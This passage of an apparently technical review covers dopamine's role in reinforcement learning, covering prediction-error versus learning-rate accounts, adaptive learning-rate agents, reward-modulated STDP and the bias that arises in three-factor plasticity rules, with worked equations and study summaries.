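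The laser might instead have made the food more rewarding. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) tested this in 36 rats in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*. In the main group, they activated dopamine neurons whenever food arrived, first while the rats learned that cue A predicted food, and then while a second cue, X, accompanied A. If the activation were an extra reward, the rats would have come to expect it in the first phase and would have learned nothing about X from it in the second.

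The rats learned about X anyway. The share of time they spent at the food port was only 0.4 percentage points lower during X than during a control cue that nothing had blocked. The gap was at least 10 points in each of the three comparison groups: rats that lacked the light-sensitive protein, rats that received the laser between trials, and rats that received it with the control cue. In *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on research into the same question, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) also conclude that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not just by changing the perceived value of the reward.

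Other recent work also treats dopamine as an error signal, but not only for reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions rather than value. An agent that copied these findings would need more than one error signal.

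The main weakness of the blocking evidence is how strong the stimulation was. Usypchuk and colleagues used two-second trains of light pulses, while a natural burst after a reward lasts 0.2 seconds or less.

### The case for the gain

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, matched their dopamine stimulation to natural bursts. They trained thirsty, head-fixed mice on a task in which a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after the end of a half-second tone. The water came whatever the mouse did, but over about 800 trials the mice learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived.

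Coddington and colleagues built an agent called ACTR, which learns a policy (a rule for action) directly, without first learning values. A small recurrent network controls when the simulated mouse licks. After each trial, the agent compares how fast it collected the water with how fast it expected to, and this performance error directs the weight changes. A separate dopamine-like signal, the sum of the agent's reaction to the water and the resulting switch to licking, sets the size of the update, acting as the learning rate. Although ACTR never computes a reward prediction error, this signal is larger for unexpected water than for expected water, as the real dopamine response is. Over 24 simulations, the agent ended up performing worse when the dopamine-like signal carried the error instead or when the learning rate was constant.

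The decisive experiment used the contrast in the middle row of the table. A mouse that licks before the water comes collects it about as fast as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and its errors tend to be negative. A mouse that has not licked in advance can hardly do worse than expected, so its errors tend to be positive. Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water, only on trials with early licking in five mice and only on trials without it in six others. If dopamine reinforced whatever the animal had just done, the first group should have learned to lick early more often. Instead, it ended up licking early less than the second group, as the gain account predicts.

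Stronger stimulation reversed the effect. When four new mice received longer, more powerful pulses on trials with early licking, they licked early more often. In a separate test, the researchers paired a flash of light with stimulation for five daily sessions. The mice developed a dopamine response to the flash when the pulses produced 5.5 times the natural response to a reward, but not when they produced about 1.4 times that response. Coddington and colleagues conclude that natural bursts set the learning rate, while unnaturally large ones act partly as an error. If they are right, the blocking experiments may show only the effects of excessive dopamine.

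The groups were very small, however, and the argument depends on the sign of an error that nobody can observe, which the researchers estimated from licking and collection times. They also found that, among nine mice, those with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials tended to be slower to collect it at the end (a correlation of 0.81). This counts against the idea that a bigger burst is a bigger teaching signal, but it is also not obvious why a higher learning rate would slow a mouse down. In ACTR, this happens because a strong initial reaction to the water leaves less need to learn to prepare for it.

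### Recordings while the learning rate changes

The last row of the table requires animals whose learning rate varies. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, trained 347 rats on a task in which a tone signalled how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres. Blocks with only small or only large offers alternated with mixed blocks, without warning. The rats started the next trial sooner when recent offers had been large, so the delay showed how highly they valued their situation. This delay depended on fewer past offers in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten, so the rats learned faster just after a change.

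Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the same region that Coddington and colleagues studied, followed the prediction error rather than the learning rate. Across 14 rats and 994 sessions, it rose and fell with the error by about the same amount early and late in a block. It also behaved like a signed error when the same offer appeared in different blocks, since 20 microlitres raised dopamine in a poor block and lowered it in a rich one. These results contradict both the gain account and the idea that dopamine carries the product.

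Mah and colleagues suggest that a difference in training explains the disagreement. Their rats were experts that only had to keep track of the current block, while Coddington's mice were still learning what to do. The methods also differ, since Mah and colleagues recorded dopamine but did not alter it in this experiment. For an agent that has learned its task and must track changes in it, the rat results are the closer comparison, and they support an M that carries only the error.

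An agent can also adapt quickly without any change in α if its predictions depend on a belief about the hidden situation. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes mice that chose between two options while the better one switched at random. Models that updated the probability of each hidden state by Bayes' rule matched both the choices and the dopamine release better than the alternatives. In such a model, a change in belief after a switch can sharply change the prediction, and therefore the error. Mah and colleagues found this kind of influence only in part, with accumbens dopamine reflecting what they call expected uncertainty but not unexpected uncertainty. Beliefs about the hidden block did not affect dopamine when the rats heard an offer, but uncertainty about whether a promised reward would come did affect it during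 the wait.

Time between rewards also affects the learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water in mice. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn the association when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. For intervals from 30 to 600 seconds, learning per trial was proportional to the time T between rewards. If learning per trial is kT, with k a constant, and a session of length L contains L/T trials, then total learning is kL. Running a tenth as many trials in the same session therefore doesn't reduce total learning. The rule did not hold at an interval of an hour, where the mice took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

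A standard TD agent has no such rule, since its α does not depend on the time between experiences. Burke and colleagues' best-fitting TD model needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart, even after they scaled its learning rate by the interval. The model that fitted best overall estimates, at each reward, how often the tone came before it. Because it updates this estimate only at rewards, it must learn more from each one when rewards are rare to cover the same stretch of past time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials when they were further apart, about 3.6 instead of 36. Whatever sets the learning rate therefore affects the growth of the dopamine signal as well as behaviour, but the experiment does not identify it.

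Some positions lie between error and gain. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2017) starts from the idea that the brain scales an error by how much rewards usually vary. An error of 10 points counts as 2 if the standard deviation is 5 points, and as 0.5 if it is 20. The scaled error keeps its sign but already contains part of the learning rate. *The phantastic organ* (2026) presents a more radical view, in which dopamine encodes confidence in the current plan. An unexpected reward raises that confidence and a disappointment lowers it, so the signal looks like a reward prediction error in many experiments. The confidence and reward prediction error views predict different signals when an animal receives information that helps it choose but brings no reward.

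### Drugs that raise dopamine

In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (2019), Cook and colleagues gave 102 healthy volunteers 20 milligrams of methylphenidate on one day and a placebo on another. The drug blocks the transporters that remove dopamine and noradrenaline. The study was double-blind. Participants chose between a blue and a green box, one of which was rewarded more often. The odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile phases. A frame around one box marked it as the advised choice, but the advice was only sometimes useful.

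| | Stable phases | Volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate on placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Learning rate on methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |
| Best learning rate for the task | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On the drug but not on placebo, participants adjusted their learning rate to the phase, although both rates were still too high. The effect applied to what they learned from the boxes, but not to how far they trusted the advice.

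Methylphenidate widened the difference between the two learning rates, whereas a drug that only increased a dopamine gain would have raised both. This suggests that methylphenidate acted on whatever adjusts the rate. But it also increases noradrenaline, so the experiment cannot show that dopamine was responsible. Participants made 69 per cent of their choices correctly with or without the drug. The balance between personal experience and advice explained far more of the variation in the drug's effect on accuracy than the learning rates did.

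Two further studies show that the effect depends on the person. In *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* (2021), the same dose lowered the effective learning rate in people with a large working memory, which improved their performance. Kirschner and colleagues gave 94 people 20 milligrams of methamphetamine in a task whose odds changed every 30 to 35 trials. Their model includes a parameter for how strongly a surprise raises the learning rate. The drug reduced this parameter from 0.30 to 0.24 on average, mainly in people who had done poorly in an earlier session without drugs. It also raised those participants' accuracy from 69 to 74 per cent later in each block, when the odds were hard to read. They had apparently been mistaking noise for change. In both studies the drug helped people ignore misleading outcomes, which, again, a simple increase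 in gain would not do.

### Agents that set their own learning rate

An agent can adjust its learning rate without broadcasting a gain. In Farashahi and colleagues' model, each synapse has its own learning rate, which changes through metaplasticity. Metaplasticity alters how easily a synapse's strength will change later, but not its present strength. A synapse is either weak or strong, and within each strength it has four hidden states, from shallow to deep. The deeper its state, the less likely a synapse is to switch strength. A reward for the chosen option makes a weak synapse more likely to become strong and moves a strong synapse into a deeper state. A missing reward does the opposite. The fraction of strong synapses is the model's estimate of the chance of reward.

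The effective learning rate therefore depends on which states the synapses are in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward makes a weak synapse strong with probability 0.5 if the synapse is in a shallow state and 0.05 if it is in the deepest state. If all the weak synapses are shallow, the learning rate for rewards is 0.5. If 90 per cent of them are in the deepest state and the rest are shallow, it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095.

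Farashahi and colleagues tested the model on their task with swapping odds. When swaps were rare, the synapses moved into deep states and changed little after misleading outcomes. When swaps were frequent, the synapses did not have time to reach those states and stayed easy to change. The same parameters thus gave different learning rates in different environments, with no running averages to tune. The adjustment has a drawback just after a swap, when synapses for the newly better option are still in deep weak states. At first they change slowly after rewards and quickly after contrary outcomes, and the pattern reverses as the block goes on. The model predicted monkeys' choices more accurately than mathematically optimal models did. In this design, reward sets the direction of the change and the synapse's history sets its size, which agrees with Mah and colleagues' finding that the learning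 rate varied while dopamine's response to errors did not.

Mah and colleagues' model of their rats explicitly estimates which block the rat is in, using Bayes' rule, and multiplies the learning rate by how much that estimate has just changed. This gives results close to those of a full statistical search for change points, which requires computation that grows with the square of the number of trials. But the agent must be given the possible kinds of block in advance, while metaplastic synapses don't need this information.

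Lee and colleagues' Doya-DaYu agent, named after Doya and after Dayan and Yu, estimates the two kinds of uncertainty directly. It replaces unexpected uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty (E), which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. It replaces expected uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty (A), the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. The learning rate for an action is

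α = E / (E + A)

With E = 0.5 and A = 1.5, α is 0.25. If a change raises E to 4.5, α rises to 0.75. The formula resembles the gain of a Kalman filter, which tracks a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The agent also sets the inverse temperature β to 1 divided by the average of E over all actions, so it explores more when this average is high. Lee and colleagues follow Doya in assigning the learning rate to acetylcholine, so the agent's adaptive learning rate is not a dopamine-like signal.

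Lee and colleagues measured E by training a group of learners in parallel and taking the variance of their estimates, and A by keeping a running average of the squared error, δ². They tested the agent on a bandit task, in which it repeatedly chose between five options with unknown payouts. The options had average payouts between −5 and 5 and standard deviations of up to 2. After every 500 steps, there was a 40 per cent chance that all the payouts would change.

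The comparison agents were a softmax learner and Discounted-UCB, which gives less weight to old data and adds a bonus to uncertain options. Over 210 runs, the Doya-DaYu agent's learning rate and exploration jumped after each change in payouts and then declined. It lost more than the other agents just after a change but did better by the end of each set of payouts, and its total losses were lower. Versions that received the true uncertainties did even better.

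Part of that gap probably comes from how the agent measures noise. A sudden change produces large errors, which inflate the estimate of A as well as E. If a payout drops by 5, δ² is 25, and a running average with a rate of 0.1 raises A from 1 to 3.4 in one step. With E still at 1, the learning rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.23 when it should rise. The learners' disagreement evidently grew fast enough to prevent this in the bandit task, where the agent has only five values to learn and no sequence of states to plan for. Lee and colleagues only outline a version of the agent for deep networks and propose a navigation task to test it.

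## How can a late reward change the right synapses in a spiking network?

Dopamine may reach a synapse seconds after the spikes that led to the reward, and in the meantime the same neurons keep firing for other reasons. Psychologists call this the distal reward problem, and it arises whether dopamine carries an error or sets a gain. *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling* (Izhikevich, 2012), a patent on simulations first published in 2007, describes how earlier models avoided it. Some kept the network silent during the wait, so that the last neurons to fire were the responsible ones. Others kept the responsible neurons firing until the reward came. Neither method suits a robot, because it keeps sensing and moving while it waits.

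### The equations of R-STDP

Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) is a three-factor rule in which STDP feeds the eligibility trace e and the dopamine concentration D serves as the modulator signal:

de/dt = −e/τₑ + STDP(Δt) at the second spike of each pair

dD/dt = −D/τ_D + dopamine release

dw/dt = e × D

The STDP window has the usual form. In Izhikevich's simulations, the eligibility trace decays with a time constant τₑ of 1 second, and the dopamine concentration D decays with a time constant τ_D of 0.2 seconds. A reward raises D by 0.5 micromolar, which is 250 times the background level of 0.002 micromolar.

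Suppose a spike pair sets the trace to 1 and the reward comes T seconds later. By then the trace has fallen to exp(−T/τₑ), which is 0.37 after one second, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. Dopamine and the trace then decay together, and the total weight change from a reward pulse of size D₀ is

Δw = exp(−T/τₑ) × D₀ × τₑτ_D/(τₑ + τ_D)

With Izhikevich's settings, the last factor is 0.167. A reward after two seconds changes the weight by 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.011, compared with 0.083 for an immediate reward. Background dopamine contributes another 0.002 over the life of the trace, whether or not a reward comes. A reward delayed by two seconds has five to six times the effect of the background, but one delayed by three seconds has only about twice the effect.

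### Separating causes from coincidences

As with any three-factor rule, a reward also affects synapses whose neurons fired together by chance beforehand, and the right synapse stands out from these only with repetition. With STDP, neurons that fire together by chance do so in varying order, so the gains and losses at their synapses tend to cancel, while a synapse whose neurons regularly fire in the right order gains a little each time. Izhikevich also made the area of the weakening half of the STDP window 50 per cent larger than that of the strengthening half, so chance pairings weaken a synapse on average.

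Random firing during the wait could still spoil the trace of the right synapse. The rate of chance pairings is the product of the two firing rates and the width of the window. With a 50-millisecond window, two neurons that each fire once per second produce a chance pairing only once every 20 seconds, but at ten spikes per second they produce five every second.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let each chance pairing add 1 to the trace or subtract 1 from it with equal probability, and let λ be the number of such pairings per second. The random part of the trace then has a variance of λτₑ/2. Over N rewards, the consistent part of the weight change grows in proportion to N and the random part in proportion to √N. The consistent part reaches three times the random part when

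N = 9 × (λτₑ/2) × exp(2T/τₑ)

| Delay | Trace remaining | Rewards needed at 1 spike per second | Rewards needed at 10 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.37 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 seconds | 0.14 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 3 seconds | 0.05 | 91 | 9,100 |

Each extra second of delay multiplies the number of rewards needed by 7.4, and a tenfold increase in firing rate multiplies it by 100, so R-STDP can learn from rewards delayed by seconds only if neurons fire rarely. The absolute numbers are too high, because the spikes in most chance pairings are too far apart to change the trace by a full unit, but the proportions hold.

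### The simulations of 2007

Two other studies tested related rules in the same year. Florian (2007), in *Reinforcement learning through modulation of spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, used small layered networks. The main task was XOR, in which the output neuron should be active if exactly one of two inputs is on. Farries and Fairhall (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning With Modulated Spike Timing–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, trained neurons to fire at chosen times.

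| Simulation | Network | Task | Reward delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 1,000 neurons, 100,000 synapses | Strengthen one randomly chosen synapse | 1 to 3 seconds | Success in 42 of 50 runs, after about 40 rewards |
| Izhikevich | Same | Respond to a stimulus with group A, not group B | Up to 1 second | Nearly 80 per cent correct within 100 trials; all 20 runs learned |
| Florian | 60 input, 60 hidden and 1 output neuron | XOR, inputs coded by firing rate | 1 millisecond | Success in 99.1 per cent of runs without a trace, 98.2 per cent with one |
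| Florian | 2 input, 20 hidden and 1 output neuron | XOR, inputs coded by spike times | 1 millisecond | Success in 89.7 per cent of runs without a trace, 99.5 per cent with one |
| Farries and Fairhall | 1,000 inputs, 1 output neuron | Fire at one chosen moment | None | Accurate in under 1,000 trials |

In Izhikevich's first task, the chosen synapse started with a weight of zero. A reward followed whenever the receiving neuron happened to fire within 10 milliseconds after the sending neuron, which at first occurred only every few minutes. As the synapse grew stronger, these pairings and the rewards that followed them became three times as frequent. In the successful runs, it was the only one of the 80,000 excitatory synapses to reach the maximum weight within an hour of simulated time.

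A second experiment imitated Pavlovian conditioning. Izhikevich defined 100 stimuli, each making a different random set of 50 neurons fire together, and presented about five per second in random order. Only one stimulus led to a reward, which came up to a second later, so several irrelevant stimuli could occur in between. After about 100 rewards, the network responded much more strongly to the rewarded stimulus.

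In the choice task, the network also relearned. When Izhikevich began to reward group B after 400 trials, its preference switched in fewer than 50 trials. The learning was not very selective, however, because some neurons in group B fired even on trials that A won, and the reward strengthened their connections too.

Izhikevich then let 100 neurons in the network control dopamine release. Their response moved from the rewarding stimulus to a cue about a second earlier, and then to a still earlier cue, as in Schultz's monkeys. But the signal was not a full temporal-difference error, because it did not dip when an expected reward failed to arrive. Nothing in the network represented when the reward was due.

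Florian started from theory. In this derivation, each neuron is a separate agent that either fires or stays silent at every moment, and all neurons receive the same reward. To increase the average reward, each synapse should add to its trace

(1/p) × ∂p/∂w if the neuron fires

−(1/(1 − p)) × ∂p/∂w if it does not

where p is the probability of firing and ∂p/∂w is how much that probability rises with the weight. Suppose an input spike has just arrived, p is 0.1 and ∂p/∂w is 0.2. If the neuron fires, the trace gains 0.2/0.1 = 2. If it stays silent, the trace loses 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. Silence is nine times as likely, so the average is zero, and only a reward that depends on what the neuron did can move the weight consistently.

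The gain resembles the strengthening half of STDP, but the loss occurs when an input fails to make the neuron fire rather than when the spikes come in reverse order. Florian could derive the usual weakening half only by assuming that sending neurons raise their firing thresholds when their receiving neurons are too active. The networks in the table used a simpler rule that multiplies ordinary STDP by a positive or negative reward. The derivation suggests this rule but does not prove it.

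Izhikevich argued that R-STDP cannot reinforce changes in firing rate. When two neurons fire fast, their spikes form many pairs in random order, and weakening outweighs strengthening because that half of the STDP window is larger. Florian's network nevertheless learned XOR from firing rates. This probably worked because Florian made both halves of the window equal and the reward came one millisecond after each output spike, when it mostly affected the strengthening that this spike had just caused. The test was also lenient, since a run counted as a success if the output rate was lower with both inputs on than with one.

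According to Florian, the version with a trace can also learn from delayed reward. But the trace in the XOR tests had a time constant of only 25 milliseconds, so 2 per cent of it would remain after 100 milliseconds and almost none after a second.

Farries and Fairhall left the delay for some other system to handle. Their reward signal measured, moment by moment, how closely the output matched a target, and it had to arrive at the same time as the spikes being evaluated. They suggested that dopamine neurons might predict this match from the activity that drives the output.

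Farries and Fairhall compared two kinds of reward signal. The first was always positive, so it acted as a gain on STDP. The output neuron learned to fire close to the target time of 500 milliseconds but kept an unwanted spike at about 800 milliseconds, because even a small reward strengthened the synapses behind that spike. They then subtracted a running average from the reward, so that a worse result than usual turned strengthening into weakening, and the unwanted spike disappeared.

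The model also needed a way to make a silent neuron fire, since STDP changes nothing without spikes. It slowly raises all the input weights of a neuron that fires too little. When the target firing time moved from 500 to 700 milliseconds, the neuron first stopped firing at the old time, and then its weights rose until it fired at new times. The reward preserved the spikes near 700 milliseconds.

A single shared reward was not enough to teach five output neurons five different spike patterns. Groups of 10 to 400 neurons did better when the target specified only what fraction of them should be active at each moment. Networks also learned faster and better after Farries and Fairhall removed both the weakening half of the STDP window and a correction that reduced the effect of spikes in rapid bursts.

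### A condition for success

These simulations showed that R-STDP could work, but not how to predict when it would. Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, derived an equation for the average weight change:

dw/dt = ∫ f(s) ∫ W(r) × R(s, r) × ν(r) dr ds

Here W(r) is the STDP change for two spikes separated by an interval r, and ν(r) is how often such pairs occur. The function f(s) is how much of the trace remains after s seconds, and R(s, r) is the average reward signal at that time. The equation assumes that weights change slowly enough for chance effects to average out.

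If reward is unrelated to a synapse's spike pairs, each pair gets the same reward on average, and the synapse follows ordinary STDP at a speed set by the mean reward. Unless that mean is zero, this creates an unsupervised bias, a weight change unrelated to what the neuron contributed. Legenstein and colleagues remove the bias by measuring reward relative to its mean.

They applied the theory to an experiment by Fetz and Baker, who rewarded monkeys for changing the firing rate of a single cortical neuron. A meter showed the monkey how active the neuron was. Within minutes, the monkeys learned to raise or lower the neuron's firing rate, and they could also learn to change the rates of two neighbouring neurons in opposite directions. The brain somehow identified which neuron determined the reward among a huge number of others.

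In the model, each spike of the chosen neuron changes the reward signal after a delay T. The signal rises for a few hundred milliseconds and then stays slightly below its mean for longer, so that the total effect is zero. If ε(s) is the shape of this response, the synapses onto the chosen neuron follow ordinary STDP when

∫ f(s + T) ε(s) ds > 0

and reversed STDP when the integral is negative. For a simple illustration, let the response be +4 for a quarter of a second and −1 for the next second, which adds up to zero. With a trace that decays over one second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the early part contributes 0.72 and the later part −0.40. The integral is 0.32, so the condition holds. It holds because the trace is still strong during the rise and has partly faded by the time of the fall.

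This condition alone does not guarantee that the neuron will fire faster. If it never fires spontaneously, there are no spike pairs to reinforce. Under STDP, its firing rate also settles at a level that depends on its inputs, so the rate can rise only if it starts below that level. Spontaneous, variable firing thus serves as exploration, like the random perturbations in Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm.

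Legenstein and colleagues tested the prediction in a network of 4,000 neurons, with the reward signal reaching all 142,813 synapses between excitatory neurons. In one simulation, spikes from neuron A raised the signal and spikes from neuron B lowered it. Over ten minutes, A's firing rate rose and B's fell. When the researchers swapped the neurons' roles, both changes reversed. The average rate of 20 other randomly chosen neurons stayed the same, and the network remained stable even though all these synapses were plastic.

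The delay in this model was only 200 milliseconds, much shorter than in Izhikevich's, so the result is stronger evidence that one shared signal can selectively change the right neuron than that it can do so after a long delay.

### When dopamine changes the window itself

In these versions of R-STDP, the spikes determine the pattern of synaptic change, and dopamine scales or reverses the whole pattern. But in slice experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the direction of change at synapses from cortex to striatum depends jointly on the order of the spikes, the dopamine level and whether the receiving neuron has D1 or D2 dopamine receptors.

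Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave (2015), in *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, turned these data into a learning rule. They defined separate STDP windows for each receptor type at high and low dopamine, extended them to other dopamine levels and added an eligibility trace. The weight change is then a function W(Δt, D) that differs between the two types of neuron, rather than the product W(Δt) × D.

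A synapse that follows such a rule cannot add all its spike pairs into one trace, because the effect of each spike order depends on a dopamine level that comes later. It needs a trace for each order:

dw/dt = a₊(D) e₊ + a₋(D) e₋

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reversed pair sets e₋ to 1 and that 0.14 of it remains two seconds later. If a₋ is −0.5 at low dopamine and +0.3 at high dopamine, the pair weakens the synapse at a rate of 0.07 when dopamine is low and strengthens it at a rate of 0.04 when dopamine is high. This change of sign would also allow the result of Brzosko and colleagues, in which dopamine turned depression into potentiation after the spikes had ended.

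Activity in D1 neurons tends to permit an action, while activity in D2 neurons tends to prevent it. Gurney and colleagues first used a model of the basal ganglia, the brain structures that include the striatum, to find out how active each type should be. The model selected an action best when its D1 neurons responded more strongly than its D2 neurons, but the D2 neurons were still somewhat active. Suppressing an action required a stronger response from the D2 neurons, although the D1 neurons could remain highly active.

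An animal could therefore stop a habit by strengthening the D2 pathway without erasing what the D1 pathway had learned. This fits the observation that extinguished habits can return. Gurney and colleagues conclude that the complicated rules at single synapses can account for how an animal learns and gives up an action. Using these rules in an artificial agent requires a second population of neurons and several more curves to fit.

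### Learning a path from a reward at its end

Ehsani and Cheng (2026), in *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection in a Closed-Loop Navigation Model*, applied dopamine-gated STDP to a simulated animal in a square arena. Place cells, which fire at particular locations, connect to one another and to a ring of action cells, whose combined activity sets the direction of movement. The learning rule is

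dw/dt = e × (n − b)

where n is the dopamine level and b is a threshold. Weights grow only when n is above b.

Ehsani and Cheng made the STDP window symmetric, following experiments on the hippocampus. Any two spikes close in time add to the trace, whatever their order, with a time constant of about 100 milliseconds. This links neighbouring places in both directions, but chance pairings now always add to the trace, so they no longer cancel out as Izhikevich's network relied on them to do.

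Two other mechanisms keep the weights under control. Connections to inhibitory neurons grow by the same rule, so a group of cells that becomes more active also receives more inhibition. During rest, the model rescales each cell's outgoing weights to a fixed total. If a cell has ten outgoing weights of 1 and one of them grows to 2, rescaling to a total of 10 reduces it to 1.82 and the others to 0.91. Without rescaling, the weights kept growing, activity spread away from the learned path, and navigation got worse.

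In the main experiment, the agent already knew an indirect route to the goal. As it moved, activity in the place cells ran ahead along the route within about 75 milliseconds, which is called preplay. Preplay activated the actions for upcoming places as well as the current one, and the ring of action cells averaged them. On a curved route, following the average direction made the agent cut the corner and take a shorter path, which the reward at the end then strengthened.

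Each reward also strengthens shorter paths more, because their traces have less time to decay. With a time constant of one second, for example, synapses active at the start of a two-second path keep 14 per cent of their trace until the reward, compared with 5 per cent on a three-second path. This decay makes late rewards hard to learn from, but it also leads the agent to prefer shorter paths.

Learning continued during rest, when bursts of spontaneous activity replayed the route. Dopamine stayed at a constant level above the threshold, so the rule became unsupervised STDP and strengthened whatever the network replayed. This helped most after a moderate number of successful trials, because the route was too weak to replay properly after only a few and there was little left to improve after many. In ten further runs, five seconds of more random replay spread the learned directions to nearby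 places and made the agent more successful from new starting points.

Unlike a long trace, replay handles delay by compressing a journey of seconds into a burst short enough for STDP to link its parts. But the model starts with a ready-made map of the arena. Its place cells also represent only location, so each place can have only one preferred direction, which becomes a problem when there are several goals or routes cross.

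## When does reward-modulated plasticity learn the wrong thing?

Farries and Fairhall's output neuron stopped firing its unwanted spike only after they subtracted a running average from the reward, and Legenstein and colleagues measured reward relative to its mean. Both steps matter because of how averages behave in any rule that multiplies a modulator signal M by a Hebbian term H, such as an eligibility trace.

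### Covariance and bias

On any trial, M equals its mean plus a deviation m, and H equals its mean plus a deviation h. Multiplying the two gives

M × H = E[M] E[H] + E[M] h + E[H] m + m h

Deviations from a mean average zero, so the two middle terms vanish over many trials. The average of m × h is the covariance of M and H. The average weight change, leaving out the learning rate, is therefore

E[M × H] = Cov(M, H) + E[M] × E[H]

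The covariance is positive if M tends to be high on the trials when H is high. Only this part depends on whether the neuron's activity was related to the reward. The second part, the unsupervised bias, would be just as large if the same rewards came at random.

Suppose that half of the trials have H = 2 and a reward of 1, and the other half have H = 1 and no reward.

| | H | Reward | Change if M = reward | Change if M = reward − 0.5 |
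|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the trials | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other half | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

When M is the raw reward, the average change is 1. The bias contributes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the covariance contributes 0.25. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 removes the bias and leaves the covariance of 0.25.

The bias also disappears if H averages zero, whatever M does. A designer can therefore correct either the modulator signal or the Hebbian term.

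### A baseline that is slightly off

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, compared the two corrections. R-STDP relies on the first, because ordinary STDP rarely averages zero. R-max, a rule that theorists derived from the goal of maximising reward, has the second built in. Its Hebbian term is

H = (actual spikes − expected spikes) × recent input

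The expected number of spikes follows from the neuron's voltage at that moment. As in the trace Florian derived, the difference between the actual and expected number of spikes averages zero for any input. However, each synapse needs its neuron's firing probability, while R-STDP needs only the spike times.

In the main task, five output neurons received the same one-second spike pattern from 50 inputs, and each had to reproduce its own target spike train. A score between 0 and 1 measured how well each neuron did. The network received only the average of the five scores, once, at the end of each trial. M was this reward minus its running average over about five trials, plus a constant error that Frémaux and colleagues could set. They ran 5,000 trials with each of 20 sets of patterns.

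Without the error, both rules learned the task. R-STDP failed once the error reached about 25 per cent of the reward's standard deviation. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.04, a baseline that is wrong by 0.01 is enough to cause failure. With an error of −40 per cent, the network ended up worse than before training. R-STDP failed because the neurons fired their first spike too early when M was too high on average, as they do under plain STDP, and too late when M was too low. Changing the shape of the STDP window did not help, nor did making the weight changes depend on the current weight.

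R-max tolerated the same errors much better, though its performance declined gradually as they grew. A much lower learning rate and 80,000 trials restored R-max's performance but not R-STDP's. The decline in R-max therefore comes from noise in the updates. Suppose H is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is 10.5 when H is +1 and 9.5 when H is −1. The average change is 0.5 with or without a baseline. Without one, each update is either +10.5 or −9.5, but subtracting a baseline of 10 makes every update 0.5.

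### One average for two tasks

A running average works as a baseline while the task stays the same, but it fails when an agent practises two tasks in random order and one gives larger rewards. Suppose task B is the one in the table, and task A has the same values of H but gives 1 more reward on every trial, so that its rewards are 2 and 1. The mean reward is 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, and the running average settles near 1.

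| | Mean of M | Covariance | Bias | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | +0.5 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +1 |
| Task B | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

M averages zero across the two tasks combined, but the synapses used in task B weaken even when their activity brings reward. Performance in B then drops, which lowers its mean reward and increases the bias further. In one of Frémaux and colleagues' simulations, R-STDP improved on two interleaved patterns for about 4,000 trials while the rewards for the two patterns happened to be similar. Then a small gap opened between the rewards, and performance fell back to its starting level and stayed there.

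A separate average for each task serves as a simple critic and removes both biases in the example. In Frémaux and colleagues' simulations, R-STDP with such a critic learned at least 32 patterns at once, if a single set of weights could produce them all. Without a critic, it did worse than a network with fixed, equal weights when learning two or more patterns. R-max did not need a critic but learned better with one, because the critic reduced noise.

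In a larger task, 200 output neurons jointly traced two paths through three-dimensional space. R-STDP with a simple running average again succeeded if each path had its own blocks of 500 trials. An agent without a critic can thus learn several tasks if a trainer presents them in separate blocks.

The critic in these simulations was only a table of averages that the program kept. A real critic has to learn its predictions, and R-STDP cannot train it because R-STDP learns properly only once those predictions are accurate and the average error is zero. Frémaux and colleagues regard this as a strong argument against R-STDP as a model of the brain. TD learning can train the critic because it learns while the error is not zero and stops when the error reaches zero. An agent can therefore use TD learning for its critic and a covariance rule for its actor.

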